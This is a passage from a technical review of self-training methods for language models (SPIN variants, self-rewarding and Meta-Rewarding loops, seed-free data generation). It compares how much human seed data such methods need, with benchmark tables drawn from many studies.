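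T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third answer, generated by the model as it was before any self-play. Training still favours the demonstration over the current model's answer. From the second round, it also favours the current answer over the original one, but gives this preference a tenth of the weight. For a prompt asking for a thank-you card, the original answer was a list of questions such as "What is the organization's mission?", which gave the model a clear difference to learn from. T-SPIN also removes the reference model, so a higher training reward always means the model is more likely to generate that answer.

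Both teams tested their method against SPIN with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks, but the teams chose different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a study.

| Study and starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chen and colleagues, Mistral 7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
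| | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues, Mistral 7B | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues, Zephyr | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN improved Mistral 7B, a base model, only slightly, but it helped Zephyr more, which had already been through SFT. Its original success may therefore have depended on the 200,000 demonstrations used before self-play began. SPACE and T-SPIN also achieved better results than SPIN with the same demonstrations, so SPIN plateaued in these runs before the model had learned all it could from the data.

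T-SPIN's gain has more than one cause. When Wang, Sun and colleagues removed the comparison with the original answers, Zephyr still reached 41.79 by the fifth round, ahead of SPIN but behind the full method. Removing the reference model therefore seems to help even without that comparison.

Li, Zhang and colleagues replace the logistic loss with a least-squares one. Their method, SPIF, pushes the scaled log ratio towards 0.5 for demonstrations and −0.5 for generated answers, so the loss does not reward widening the gap indefinitely. The gradient stayed between about 10 and 100. After three rounds of SPIF with 50,000 demonstrations, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B averaged 66.7 on four benchmarks, up from 63.2. SPACE reached 65.7, while SPIN (64.8) did no better than plain SFT (64.9).

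Qwen3-14B gained only 1.1 points from SPIF, compared with 3.4 for the 4B model. A stronger model may have less to learn from the same fixed source, but the 14B model also started with higher scores and had less room to improve. When the researchers ran SPIF on the 4B model for six rounds, the gains levelled off after the third. They take this as evidence that self-play of this kind can't improve a model indefinitely.

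### Whether fewer demonstrations are enough

The test of dataset size for SPACE is cleaner than the one for SPIN because it starts from Mistral 7B, which had not been through SFT on UltraChat. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the model with SPACE for two rounds on 12,000, 25,000 or 50,000 demonstrations. They compared the results with SFT on 100,000 demonstrations, on 200,000, and on the 200,000 repeated twice. SFT performance levelled off as the data grew, and SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations beat SFT with 200,000.

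The main claim for T-SPIN is that it matches SFT with a quarter of the data. On Zephyr, two rounds with 50,000 demonstrations scored 42.56, compared with 40.65 for SFT on the same 50,000 and 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000. But Zephyr had already been trained on the full dataset, so this test has the same flaw as the original one. The Mistral 7B results are more informative. SFT on 200,000 demonstrations scored 44.17, and T-SPIN took four rounds to pass it. T-SPIN did save demonstrations in that case, but it required repeated generation and training.

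Generating more answers per demonstration didn't reduce the need for demonstrations much either. The extra answers made the model improve sooner, but it ended up at about the same level. With one generated answer for each of the 50,000 demonstrations, SPACE averaged 50.18 after the first round, and with three it averaged 51.25. By the third round both averaged 51.83, and seven answers per demonstration gave 51.75.

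## Experiments that shrink, change or remove the seed set

Self-Instruct, Humpback and the self-rewarding models each ran with a seed of one size. To learn how much seed data such a method needs, researchers have to change the seed and keep the rest of the pipeline the same. Few studies have done this, and those that have count different things, so twenty examples in a prompt, 5,000 demonstrations and 11,000 preference labels can't be compared directly. A model reads the examples in its prompt without being trained on them. It learns to reproduce a demonstration word for word, but a preference label teaches it only that one answer was better than another.

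### Five examples in a prompt instead of twenty

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DataEvolver*, compared 20 seed examples with 5. Their system converts existing raw data into better training data rather than inventing tasks, and the seed shows what a finished item should look like. For example, raw data for a science quiz might give a question, four options and the correct letter, while the seed examples also give a short reason for the answer. A language model identifies what the raw data lacks and plans the processing steps. The system tries these on a small sample, compares the results with the seed, revises the plan and then processes the whole dataset.

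Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 items prepared this way. They also repeated the run with two other sets of 20 seeds, which shows how much the scores vary by chance.

| Benchmark | Raw data | 5 seeds | 20 seeds (lowest and highest of three sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 39.4 | 51.4 | 51.9–52.5 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 86.19 | 98.02 | 98.12–98.47 |
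| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 87.21 | 90.24 | 91.88–92.18 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.43 | 89.02 | 89.19–89.49 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 52.33 | 64.98 | 66.08–67.74 |
| Spider (database queries) | 61.92 | 72.45 | 71.52–72.84 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 43.18 | 51.73 | 52.43–53.06 |

Using 5 seeds instead of the main run's 20 lowered scores by 1.1 points on average and kept nearly nine tenths of the gain over raw data. This small loss is probably real, since on six of the seven benchmarks the score with 5 seeds is below the worst score with 20. But only one set of five was tested, and it may have been an unusually poor one.

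This is good evidence that a handful of examples can convey a format and a standard of quality. We can learn little from it about how many examples a model needs to invent varied tasks, because the questions came from existing training sets. The experiment also didn't include a run with zero seeds, so some of the gain might have appeared without any.

### Fewer demonstrations

LIMA had turned a base model into a usable assistant with 1,000 demonstrations, but it generated no further data. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) tested how far a full self-training pipeline could go with little labelled data. They started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and tried to match Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned with millions of human annotations. Their seed set had 9,000 labelled examples: 5,000 demonstrations from a public dataset and 4,000 model-written answers that annotators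 had scored from 0 to 10.

The base model trains on the demonstrations. It also generates new prompts, each from three to five of the demonstration prompts, until the pool holds 100 million. In each later round, the pipeline samples 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts. A judge trained on the 4,000 scores picks the best answer to each prompt, and the base model trains on everything collected so far.

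GPT-4o graded the models on five sets of prompts:

| Model | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Base model with three examples in its prompt | 4.00 |
| After training on the 5,000 demonstrations | 7.94 |
| After ten further rounds | 8.22 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the small seed set of demonstrations accounts for 93% of the total gain from base model to assistant, or 87% with a separate reward model as the grader. Everything else, including the judge labels and about five days on 512 GPUs, added the remaining few tenths of a point. That remainder may matter more than its size suggests, because the last improvements are usually the hardest.

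Yasunaga and colleagues tested only a seed of 5,000 and list smaller and larger seeds as future work, so their results don't show whether fewer would have been enough. SPIN's comparison of 14,000 to 50,000 demonstrations doesn't show this either, because its starting model had already trained on all of them.

The baselines in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* provide a more useful test of seed size. Shen and colleagues mainly studied training without a seed, but for comparison they ran instruction backtranslation with 5%, 10% or 20% of the question–answer pairs in each of five datasets as the seed. For a dataset with 20,000 pairs, that means 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting data and measured its knowledge and reasoning.

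Quadrupling a randomly chosen seed helped very little. The average score changed by between −0.8 and +1.5 points, depending on the dataset, with a mean change of half a point. Doubling the seed from 5% to 10% made the score slightly worse on four of the five datasets, which looks like noise.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. The benchmarks don't measure how well a model chats, which better demonstrations might improve. The baseline also had no step for discarding bad pairs. Li and colleagues had found that unselected pairs didn't help in any quantity, so the lack of filtering may have hidden the benefit of a larger seed.

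### Fifteen per cent of the preference labels

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 15% of the labelled preference pairs in a dataset. For the other 85%, they kept both answers but hid which one was better.

The reward model then labels the hidden pairs. It gives each answer a probability of being good, and at first the method keeps a pair only if one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If the yeast advice gets 0.7 and "Try a different recipe" gets 0.3, the pair becomes training data with the yeast advice preferred. A pair with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 is not used. In later loops, the method can switch to accepting any pair whose scores are far enough apart, even if both scores are high. The method retrains the reward model after each loop and stops when too few pairs qualify.

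The table shows how often the Llama 3 8B reward model preferred the right answer in held-out pairs:

| Dataset | 15% of labels | 15% plus self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (conversations) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summarize (summaries) | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback (mixed instructions) | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

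Across these datasets and three models, self-labelling ended an average of 0.3 points below training on all the labels. Extra training steps could account for part of the gain from the first column to the second, since each loop trains the model further. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, training on 15% of the labels worked as well as training on all of them, even before any self-labelling, but that collection is so enormous that 15% of it is still a very large seed.

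A percentage is therefore a poor measure of seed size. The researchers used only the helpfulness conversations in HH-RLHF, and if they used all 118,000, 15% comes to roughly 11,500 labels.

The headline figure also leaves out some of the labels. Before any reward training, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from a separate 30% of the dataset, which required preference labels for that portion too. The reward model then used labels for 15% of another 65% of the dataset, or just under 10% of the whole. Together, that is about 40% of all labels, compared with 95% for the fully supervised version. The saving is still large, at more than half of the labels, but it is well below 85%.

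More human labels also helped. With 60% of the labels plus self-labelling, the HH-RLHF reward model reached 71.8% accuracy, 3.3 points above the version with 15% and slightly above the one with all labels and no self-labelling. When GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the initial 15%, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so we can't tell from success on that dataset how few *human* preferences are enough.

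The 4,000 human scores in ALMA give another estimate of what such labels contribute. Yasunaga and colleagues tested each version of their judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. Prompting the base model with three examples gave 49.2% accuracy, and training it on the human scores raised this to 66.9%. Accuracy rose to 84.6% when they replaced the judge's most probable grade with the probability-weighted average of its possible grades, which separated answers that would have tied. For example, if the judge gives a 60% probability to a 9 and 40% to an 8, the answer scores 8.6 instead of 9.

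The new arithmetic, which needed no labels, added 17.7 points, the same gain as the 4,000 human scores. Yasunaga and colleagues don't report weighted grades for the untrained judge, so some of the gain credited to human scores might have been available without them. Yuan and colleagues' loop also improved its model without examples of judging, though it produced far fewer usable pairs.

### Which examples to pick

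If a seed set is small, the choice of examples might matter more than the number. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* by letting the student, the model being trained, choose the examples. They used four small chat models and four kinds of reasoning problem, including school maths and logic puzzles.

In each iteration, the student answers the seed questions, and a selection rule picks 1,000 of them. A stronger teacher model, usually GPT-4o, writes a new question based on each selected one and solves it. The student then trains from its original state on all the data generated so far. The simplest successful rule picks the questions where the student's confidence is lowest, measured by the probability it assigns to the words in its answer.

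Choosing seeds at random required 33% to 100% more generated data to match the best selection rule. Asking GPT-4o to judge which questions were hard cost much more and worked no better overall. On the number puzzle Game of 24, choosing by a reward model's scores was worse than choosing at random, apparently because the reward model scored longer answers higher.

Selection works because harder seed questions lead to harder generated questions overall. The teacher might write an easy question from a hard seed, but across a large set, the median difficulty of the generated questions closely follows that of the seeds.

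Rules for picking a diverse seed set barely beat random selection. This is in some tension with the usual advice to vary the seed data, but each experiment covered only one narrow type of problem. Variety could easily matter more for a general assistant.

In DataEvolver, by contrast, the choice of examples hardly mattered. The three sets of 20 gave nearly the same scores, and taking all the seeds from school maths instead of competition maths lowered the competition score by only about a point. The two results are compatible because the methods used their seeds differently. Kessler and colleagues' teacher built each new question from a seed question, so a hard seed could make the training data harder. DataEvolver's seeds conveyed a format, which any well-formatted solution can do about equally well.

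The most elaborate selection is in Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*. They began with about 7 million existing instructions and had a model tag each one with the skills and knowledge it requires. They then kept four kinds:

- instructions that remained difficult for a model after fine-tuning
- instructions with rare tags
- instructions with more than four tags, which combine several skills
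- instructions whose answers the base model found very improbable

This left 1.2 million seeds. A stronger model rewrote them into harder, more varied versions, and a further step generated questions aimed at the trained model's weaknesses. The finished dataset has about 1.5 million instructions, so the seed set is nearly as large as the output. The seed set also isn't purely human, because the original pool includes datasets written by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

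Llama 3 8B trained on this data scored 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own chat version. Du and colleagues show no run with 1.2 million randomly chosen seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the four criteria. They compare subsets of 20,000 generated instructions and find that models do better when the instructions cover more topics and are more complex, with coverage seeming to matter more. This supports the aim of the selection, but the comparison measures the variety of the generated data rather than of the seed.

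### Training on unpaired text

Shen and colleagues' method, Cycle-Instruct, removes the seed set altogether. Humpback used seed pairs to train a model to write an instruction for a web passage, but Cycle-Instruct trains a model to do this using unpaired questions and answers.

It first splits a collection of text into paragraphs. Any paragraph with a question mark counts as a question, and every other paragraph counts as an answer. A model tidies both kinds into a standard form. Suppose the collection contains the question "Why is my bread so dense?" and, somewhere else, the passage about storing dahlias. Two copies of the same base model then train each other:

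1. The answering model writes a reply to the bread question.
2. The questioning model trains to recover the original bread question from that reply.
3. The questioning model writes a question for the dahlia passage.
4. The answering model trains to recover the original dahlia passage from that question.

As in back-translation between languages, the generated text is used only as input, so clumsy writing in it does limited damage. An optional filter then passes each generated text through the opposite model, measures how far the result is from the original, and removes the 5% with the largest differences.

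The question-mark rule is crude. It would treat "Write a short poem about the sea" as an answer because the sentence has no question mark. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail on text with few explicit questions.

Even so, the filtered version beat every seeded run on average. The table shows the best of six seeded runs for each dataset. These runs used seeds of 5%, 10% or 20%, chosen at random or from clusters of similar pairs.

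| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Best seeded run | Cycle-Instruct, filtered | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.13 | 50.84 | 54.17 | 54.99 |
| Dolly | 47.13 | 48.03 | 51.00 | 53.45 |
| MedAlpaca (medicine) | 58.9 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| Open Assistant | 47.13 | 50.75 | 51.98 | 51.69 |
| WikiHow | 47.13 | 49.63 | 51.07 | 50.97 |

On the medical dataset, the gap between Cycle-Instruct and the best seeded run is too small to mean much. Without the filter, Cycle-Instruct scored 63.0, just below the best seeded run, and training on all the original pairs did worse than either. On the other datasets, Cycle-Instruct leads by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

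The comparison is a little unfair to seeds because the seeded runs trained on every generated pair, whereas Humpback kept only the best-graded ones. Nobody has shown that Cycle-Instruct, which beat backtranslation without this filter, would also beat the complete method.

The "unlabelled text" was also unusually convenient. For Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly and MedAlpaca, Cycle-Instruct took existing question–answer pairs and removed one side of each. The model never saw which answer belonged to which question, but it trained on thousands of well-formed questions and answers. Cycle-Instruct also used 40,000 fragments of Open Assistant, the collection that supplied Humpback's seed, and called the result seed-free. That is more than ten times as many texts as Humpback had demonstrations. WikiHow is the closest to ordinary text, but it too consists of instructions on how to do things.

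The narrow wins over full supervision on Open Assistant and WikiHow don't show an advantage over human labels, because for the raw documents, GPT-4o mini wrote the missing halves of the pairs used to train the fully supervised model.

### Asking a tuned model for questions

A more direct way to avoid writing a seed is to ask a model that already follows instructions to write questions, but the model tends to repeat itself. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 for a random colour 1,000 times and got only 33 different colours.

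They solved this by making the model write a list before choosing. One prompt had the model list 100 colours and then give the one at a randomly selected position, which produced 383 different colours in 1,000 attempts. A longer prompt, which also had the model list 100 variants of that colour and pick from those, produced 782.

To generate a question, the prompt asks Gemini for 60 topics, selects one by number, then asks for 60 subtopics and selects one the same way. Gemini then has to write a question that requires expertise in the subtopic but isn't about the subtopic itself. Without that last condition, a request about cultural anthropology tends to produce "Who is the father of Cultural Anthropology?" The researchers obtained 11 million questions with answers from a small number of such prompts, none of which contains a human-written question as an example.

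Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on samples of this data and on two established datasets, WizardLM and UltraChat, matching the amount of text. WizardLM was developed from instructions like Alpaca's, so it derives partly and indirectly from Self-Instruct's 175 tasks.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 7.11% | 6.65 |
| GenQA, same amount of text | 7.75% | 6.67 |
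| UltraChat | 6.50% | 6.40 |
| GenQA, same amount of text | 9.31% | 6.82 |
| GenQA, all of it | 9.20% | 6.91 |

GenQA roughly matched WizardLM and did better than UltraChat. On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, all five versions averaged between 67.5% and 67.8%. Training on the full dataset was only slightly better than training on the larger sample, so the extra millions of questions may have added less variety than their number suggests.

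Magpie, another method from 2024, uses an even simpler prompt. It gives Llama 3's chat model an empty message, and the model often writes a plausible user question. When Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, the model produced answers instead of questions, and only 15% of two million outputs were unique.

The empty prompt worked far better on Llama 3. In Du and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3 8B scored 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on 300,000 Magpie examples, but only 9.1% after training on 6.5 million from GenQA. On this benchmark, the Magpie-trained model was about as good as the model that wrote its data, Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B, which scored 22.9%. Magpie's seed is effectively the tuning that Meta had already done, which Du and colleagues put at more than 10 million examples.

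### Human anchors and automatic checkers

A tuned model can still produce unsuitable output when it has no human material to start from. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, found this in a task where a model must write a sensible sentence using three to five given everyday concepts. Generating the concepts from scratch often produced unrelated words, while reusing complete human-made sets would have limited the variety.

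They solved this by keeping part of each human-made set. From a set such as "bicycle, ride, street", they drew two concepts at random, say "bicycle" and "ride", and had a model add others that fit, such as "path". The new set was different but kept a pair that people had already found natural together. They built 20,742 sets this way and generated several sentences for each.

Llama 3.1 8B trained on the resulting data produced sentences that GPT-4o rated at least as good as human-written ones 47.3% of the time, compared with 31.7% after training on the original human dataset. The sentences were also more varied. The generated data was clearly better than the human data here, but the method still needed human concept pairs to cover everyday life, and some of its prompts included human sentences as examples.

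*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) keeps the seed questions but removes the answers. Two self-play methods from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, remove both. In Absolute Zero, a model writes itself small programming problems, and a code interpreter runs the programs to find the correct answers. The pool of tasks starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematical problems for another copy to solve, and the most common answer across several attempts counts as correct.

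An interpreter can replace a human answer key for programs because running a program shows what it outputs. It can't determine whether dead yeast is the most likely cause of a dense loaf, or whether the explanation would help a beginner. Majority voting works without an interpreter, but if a model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote will select that mistake as the answer.

### Whether seeds are dispensable

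The case against seeds is fairly strong. Cycle-Instruct did better without a seed than backtranslation did with thousands of seed pairs. GenQA matched a dataset derived from human-written tasks, and Magpie, starting from an empty prompt, nearly matched the performance of a commercial chat model. Shen and colleagues add that a seed can do harm because the generated data may copy its style and narrow range of topics. A developer with access to a good chat model would probably gain little from writing 175 new tasks by hand.

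But each of these methods replaces the seed with something else that people mostly produced. GenQA and Magpie rely on chat models that companies had tuned with large amounts of annotated data. Cycle-Instruct works from a base model, but it needs a corpus full of questions and explanations. Absolute Zero uses the fewest human examples, but it is limited to tasks that a program can check. All of these methods start from models that learned from human text.

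"Seed-free" therefore means that a method needs no *new* seed set, though it can still depend on human data. The experiments don't show that a base model can become a general assistant without a tuned model, suitable human text or labelled examples to learn from. ALMA comes closer to testing this because it generates its data with only the base model, and Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that high-quality seed data remains essential.

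The table lists the main comparisons by kind of seed. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Kind of seed | Amount | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Examples in a prompt | 5 | 20 examples | 1.1 points lower on average |
| Kessler and colleagues | Examples in a prompt | 1,000 per iteration, chosen with the student's help | Random choice | Random choice needed 33–100% more generated data |
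| Zhang and colleagues | Concept pairs in a prompt | 2 concepts per new set | Training on the human dataset | 47.3% against 31.7% rated at least as good as human sentences |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Demonstrations | 5,000 | Base model with three examples | Grade of 7.94 against 4.00 |
| Shen and colleagues | Demonstrations | 20% of pairs, chosen at random | 5% of pairs | Between 0.8 points lower and 1.5 higher |
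| Shen and colleagues | None; unpaired text instead | 0 pairs | Best run with 5–20% of pairs | 0.4 to 3.3 points higher |
| Chen and colleagues | None; a tuned model instead | 0 questions | UltraChat, same amount of text | Win rate of 9.31% against 6.50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Preference labels | 15%, plus labels used in earlier fine-tuning | All labels | 0.3 points lower on average |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Human scores for answers | 4,000 | Untrained judge | Accuracy of 66.9% against 49.2% |
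| Du and colleagues | Selected instructions, human and generated | 1.2 million | Magpie's 300,000 examples | Win rate of 36.2% against 22.7%, with five times as much training data |

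## Training runs followed over several rounds

Most experiments that vary the seed compare finished models, so they can't show whether the seed's effect grew or faded along the way. That takes scores from every round. The four main methods also differ in what they re-use from the seed:

| Method | Human data that comes back | Where it enters | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Seed instructions | Six of the eight examples in each prompt for new tasks | Throughout generation, before a single training run |
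| Instruction backtranslation | 3,200 demonstrations | The training mix | Both rounds |
| Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) | Demonstrations | The preferred answer in every pair | Every round |
| Self-rewarding models | Seed instructions only | Example prompts for generating new instructions | Every round after the first model |

Self-rewarding runs are the most informative about how long a seed's influence lasts, because their human answers and rankings are a one-time seed.

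### What a proper test would compare

A proper test would run the same loop from two different seeds and compare the models after every round. Suppose only one of the seeds contains maths problems. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two models' maths scores after $t$ rounds of self-training, the share of the seed's effect that remains is

$$R_t = \frac{a_t - b_t}{a_0 - b_0}$$

If two models start 10 points apart and are 4 points apart after three rounds, 40% of the difference remains. A share above 100% would mean the loop had amplified the difference. The test would also need several runs from each seed dataset, because gaps of a point or two are often noise.

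Tests of exactly this kind are hard to find. Yuan and colleagues came close by comparing runs with and without judging examples. The gap between the runs widened, but one run also had far more training pairs than the other.

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) describes one self-training loop that picks its seed from UltraFeedback either at random or by choosing prompts that are as far apart as possible, so that they cover the whole dataset. Wider coverage reduced the variance in performance between runs by about 40%, but Mistral 7B wasn't sensitive to the choice of method. The loop may have evened out the difference between the seeds, or the difference may never have mattered. Finding out would require a comparison at every round, preferably with seeds that differ in more than coverage.

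*SAIL* (2026) trains image generators with little human feedback, but one of its experiments uses a much larger seed of about 0.8 million human preferences. Training on this seed raised the generator's score on ImageReward, an automatic estimate of how much people will like an image, from −0.01 to 0.21. Two rounds of self-training then raised it to 0.43. These rounds added about as much as the seed had, so self-training can still help even after a very large seed.

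### Where the gains stop

Several groups have repeated the self-rewarding loop with smaller models than Yuan and colleagues' 70B one:

- *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, so the only seed it adds is Yuan and colleagues' judging data. Its 20,000 training prompts also come from their work.
- Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, used about 3,400 Open Assistant demonstrations and no judging examples. Their models score an answer by how much more likely training has made it.
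- Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave Mistral 7B about 6,000 demonstrations and 2,000 judging examples. They gave Mistral 7B Instruct only the judging examples.
- *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses 5,000 demonstrations and 1,871 judging examples with Llama 3.1 8B.

In the table, the start is the model trained on the seed data. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, except in the two CREAM rows, which give average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school maths.

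| Study | Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding* | Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 | – |
| | Meta-Rewarding, same model | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 | – |
| *Temporal Self-Rewarding* | Self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 | – |
| | Temporal version, same model | 8.7 | 20.5 | 27.9 | – | – | – |
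| Zhou and colleagues | Self-rewarding, Mistral 7B | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 | – | – |
| | Self-rewarding, Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – | – |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Self-rewarding, Llama 3 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| | CREAM, same model | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

Ordinary self-rewarding peaked after one round in three of these runs and was still improving after four rounds in the other two. The longest run ended almost 12 points below its starting level. These results differ greatly from the idealized loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where the influence of a poor start provably fades and the model keeps recovering.

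The quality of the judge probably explains more of this than the seed does. Wang, He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 3,400 demonstrations, then ran the self-training loop with two different judges. When the model scored its own answers, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds. With an external reward model and the answer keys to the training questions, it rose to 59.4%. The two runs finished 19 points apart despite sharing a seed, though the answer keys made the second judge unusually strong.

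In the *Meta-Rewarding* experiments, the model reached a win rate of 27.9% after one round when it judged its own answers, but 24.6% when a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters judged them. The researchers suspect that the external judge favoured long answers.

The CREAM runs can't show a seed effect fading, because training on the seed demonstrations had raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for Llama 3 and 0.1 for Llama 2.

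### Training the judge as well

In ordinary self-rewarding, the judge gets no direct training after the seed data. *Meta-Rewarding* attributes the leveling off of gains to this, and has the model judge its own judgments too. For each prompt, the model grades each answer 11 times, and the answer whose scores vary most is selected. The model then compares the 11 judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and picks the one that better follows the grading criteria. The best and worst judgments become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

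The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% for Meta's original chat model to 39.4% after four rounds, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding. Both results include the effect of the judging seed, which had raised the win rate to 25.5% before the loop started. That small effect is uncertain because the researchers' own test of the original chat model gave 24.6%.

It is hard to say how much of the final 3.9-point lead comes from training the judge. The lead was only 0.6 points after three rounds and grew to 3.9 in the fourth, although the model was trained as a judge only in the first two. The Meta-Rewarding run also selected more strongly for short answers from the second round on. But stronger length control in the last round of the ordinary run added only 0.3 points, so length control probably isn't the whole explanation.

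### The same seed on models of six sizes

In *I-SHEEP*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the same training loop on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their method builds on Self-Instruct and includes examples from a small pool of seed tasks in the prompts every round. The current model writes 10,000 tasks with answers, scores them and discards the weak ones. The next model starts from the original base model and trains only on the new data, so earlier rounds affect it only through the quality of that data.

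The researchers used IFEval to decide when to stop training. It checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The models with up to 14 billion parameters improved through the second round, the 32B model through the third, and the 72B model through the fifth. Some of these stopping points are uncertain. The 14B model's drop in the third round, from 30.9% to 30.1%, is a difference of only four prompts, and its AlpacaEval score was still rising. Every model size used the same seed data, so the seed data can't explain why the largest model kept improving for longer.

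The scores for the 72B model were:

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompts) | 35.7% | 37.3% | 41.2% | 42.1% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| AlpacaEval | 6.6% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| MT-Bench | 6.43 | 7.90 | 7.97 | 5.45 | 5.62 | 5.75 |

Repeating the loop helped more than generating a larger dataset at once. After three rounds of 10,000 items each, the trained model scored 41.2% on IFEval. When the base model generated 20,000 or 30,000 items in a single round, the trained model scored 39.4% and 38.1%, respectively. Training on the pooled data from all three rounds gave 37.5%.

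### Skills that persist

The ability to judge solution steps in Zhang and colleagues' mathematical training loop is the best example of a seed skill that lasts. To make the judging examples, they first trained a 72B model to mark steps as good or bad, using PRM800K, a large collection of human labels for individual solution steps. They ran a tree search to generate alternative next steps for each problem and used the marks to pick the best and worst. OpenAI's o1 compared the two steps in both orders and gave an explanation for its choice. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 chose the same step in both orders and that choice matched the marks. This left 4,679 examples, of which they set aside 500 for testing.

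Neither model's judging got noticeably worse over three rounds without such examples. Before training, with three examples in the prompt, the 7B model judged 57.2% of the test pairs correctly and the 72B model 73.4%. The seed raised both above 92%. Over the three rounds, the 7B model kept 98% of that gain and the 72B model kept all of it.

No model without the judging examples went through the same rounds, so this isn't quite the $R_t$ that a proper test would measure. The rounds were also fairly light, with 400, 800 and 1,200 maths questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that judging prompts look very different from maths problems, which may have kept the maths training from damaging the judging skill. Self-training on more varied prompts could weaken that skill faster.

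The judge's agreement with Open Assistant's human rankings was less steady in the *Meta-Rewarding* run. It started at 63.2%, fell to 57.7% in the first round, rose to 66.6% in the second, and finished at 63.0%, about where it began. This is evidence that self-training did no lasting damage to the judge. It isn't evidence that the effect of the judging seed data persisted, because that data had added only 0.4 points of agreement.

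### Gaps that persist

Gaps in the seed data can also persist. Yuan and colleagues blamed their model's slow progress in mathematics on the shortage of reasoning tasks in Open Assistant. *Meta-Rewarding* reports a similar weakness in a different model trained on prompts from the same source. That model improved in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval questions, but only slightly in mathematics and travel.

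Given the shared source, a gap in the seed data is a natural explanation for the mathematics results, but a less convincing one for travel, which volunteers presumably didn't avoid. The judge may also be a cause, since Zhang and colleagues found that scoring whole solutions worked poorly even with plenty of mathematics questions.

Conversation length is a cleaner measure. The Open Assistant seed consists of opening prompts and replies, so the loop trains only on single-turn exchanges. MT-Bench scores first and second turns separately, and in the *Meta-Rewarding* experiments the scores changed as follows over four rounds:

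| Method | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 8.14 → 8.38 | 7.75 → 7.68 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 8.14 → 8.74 | 7.75 → 7.84 |

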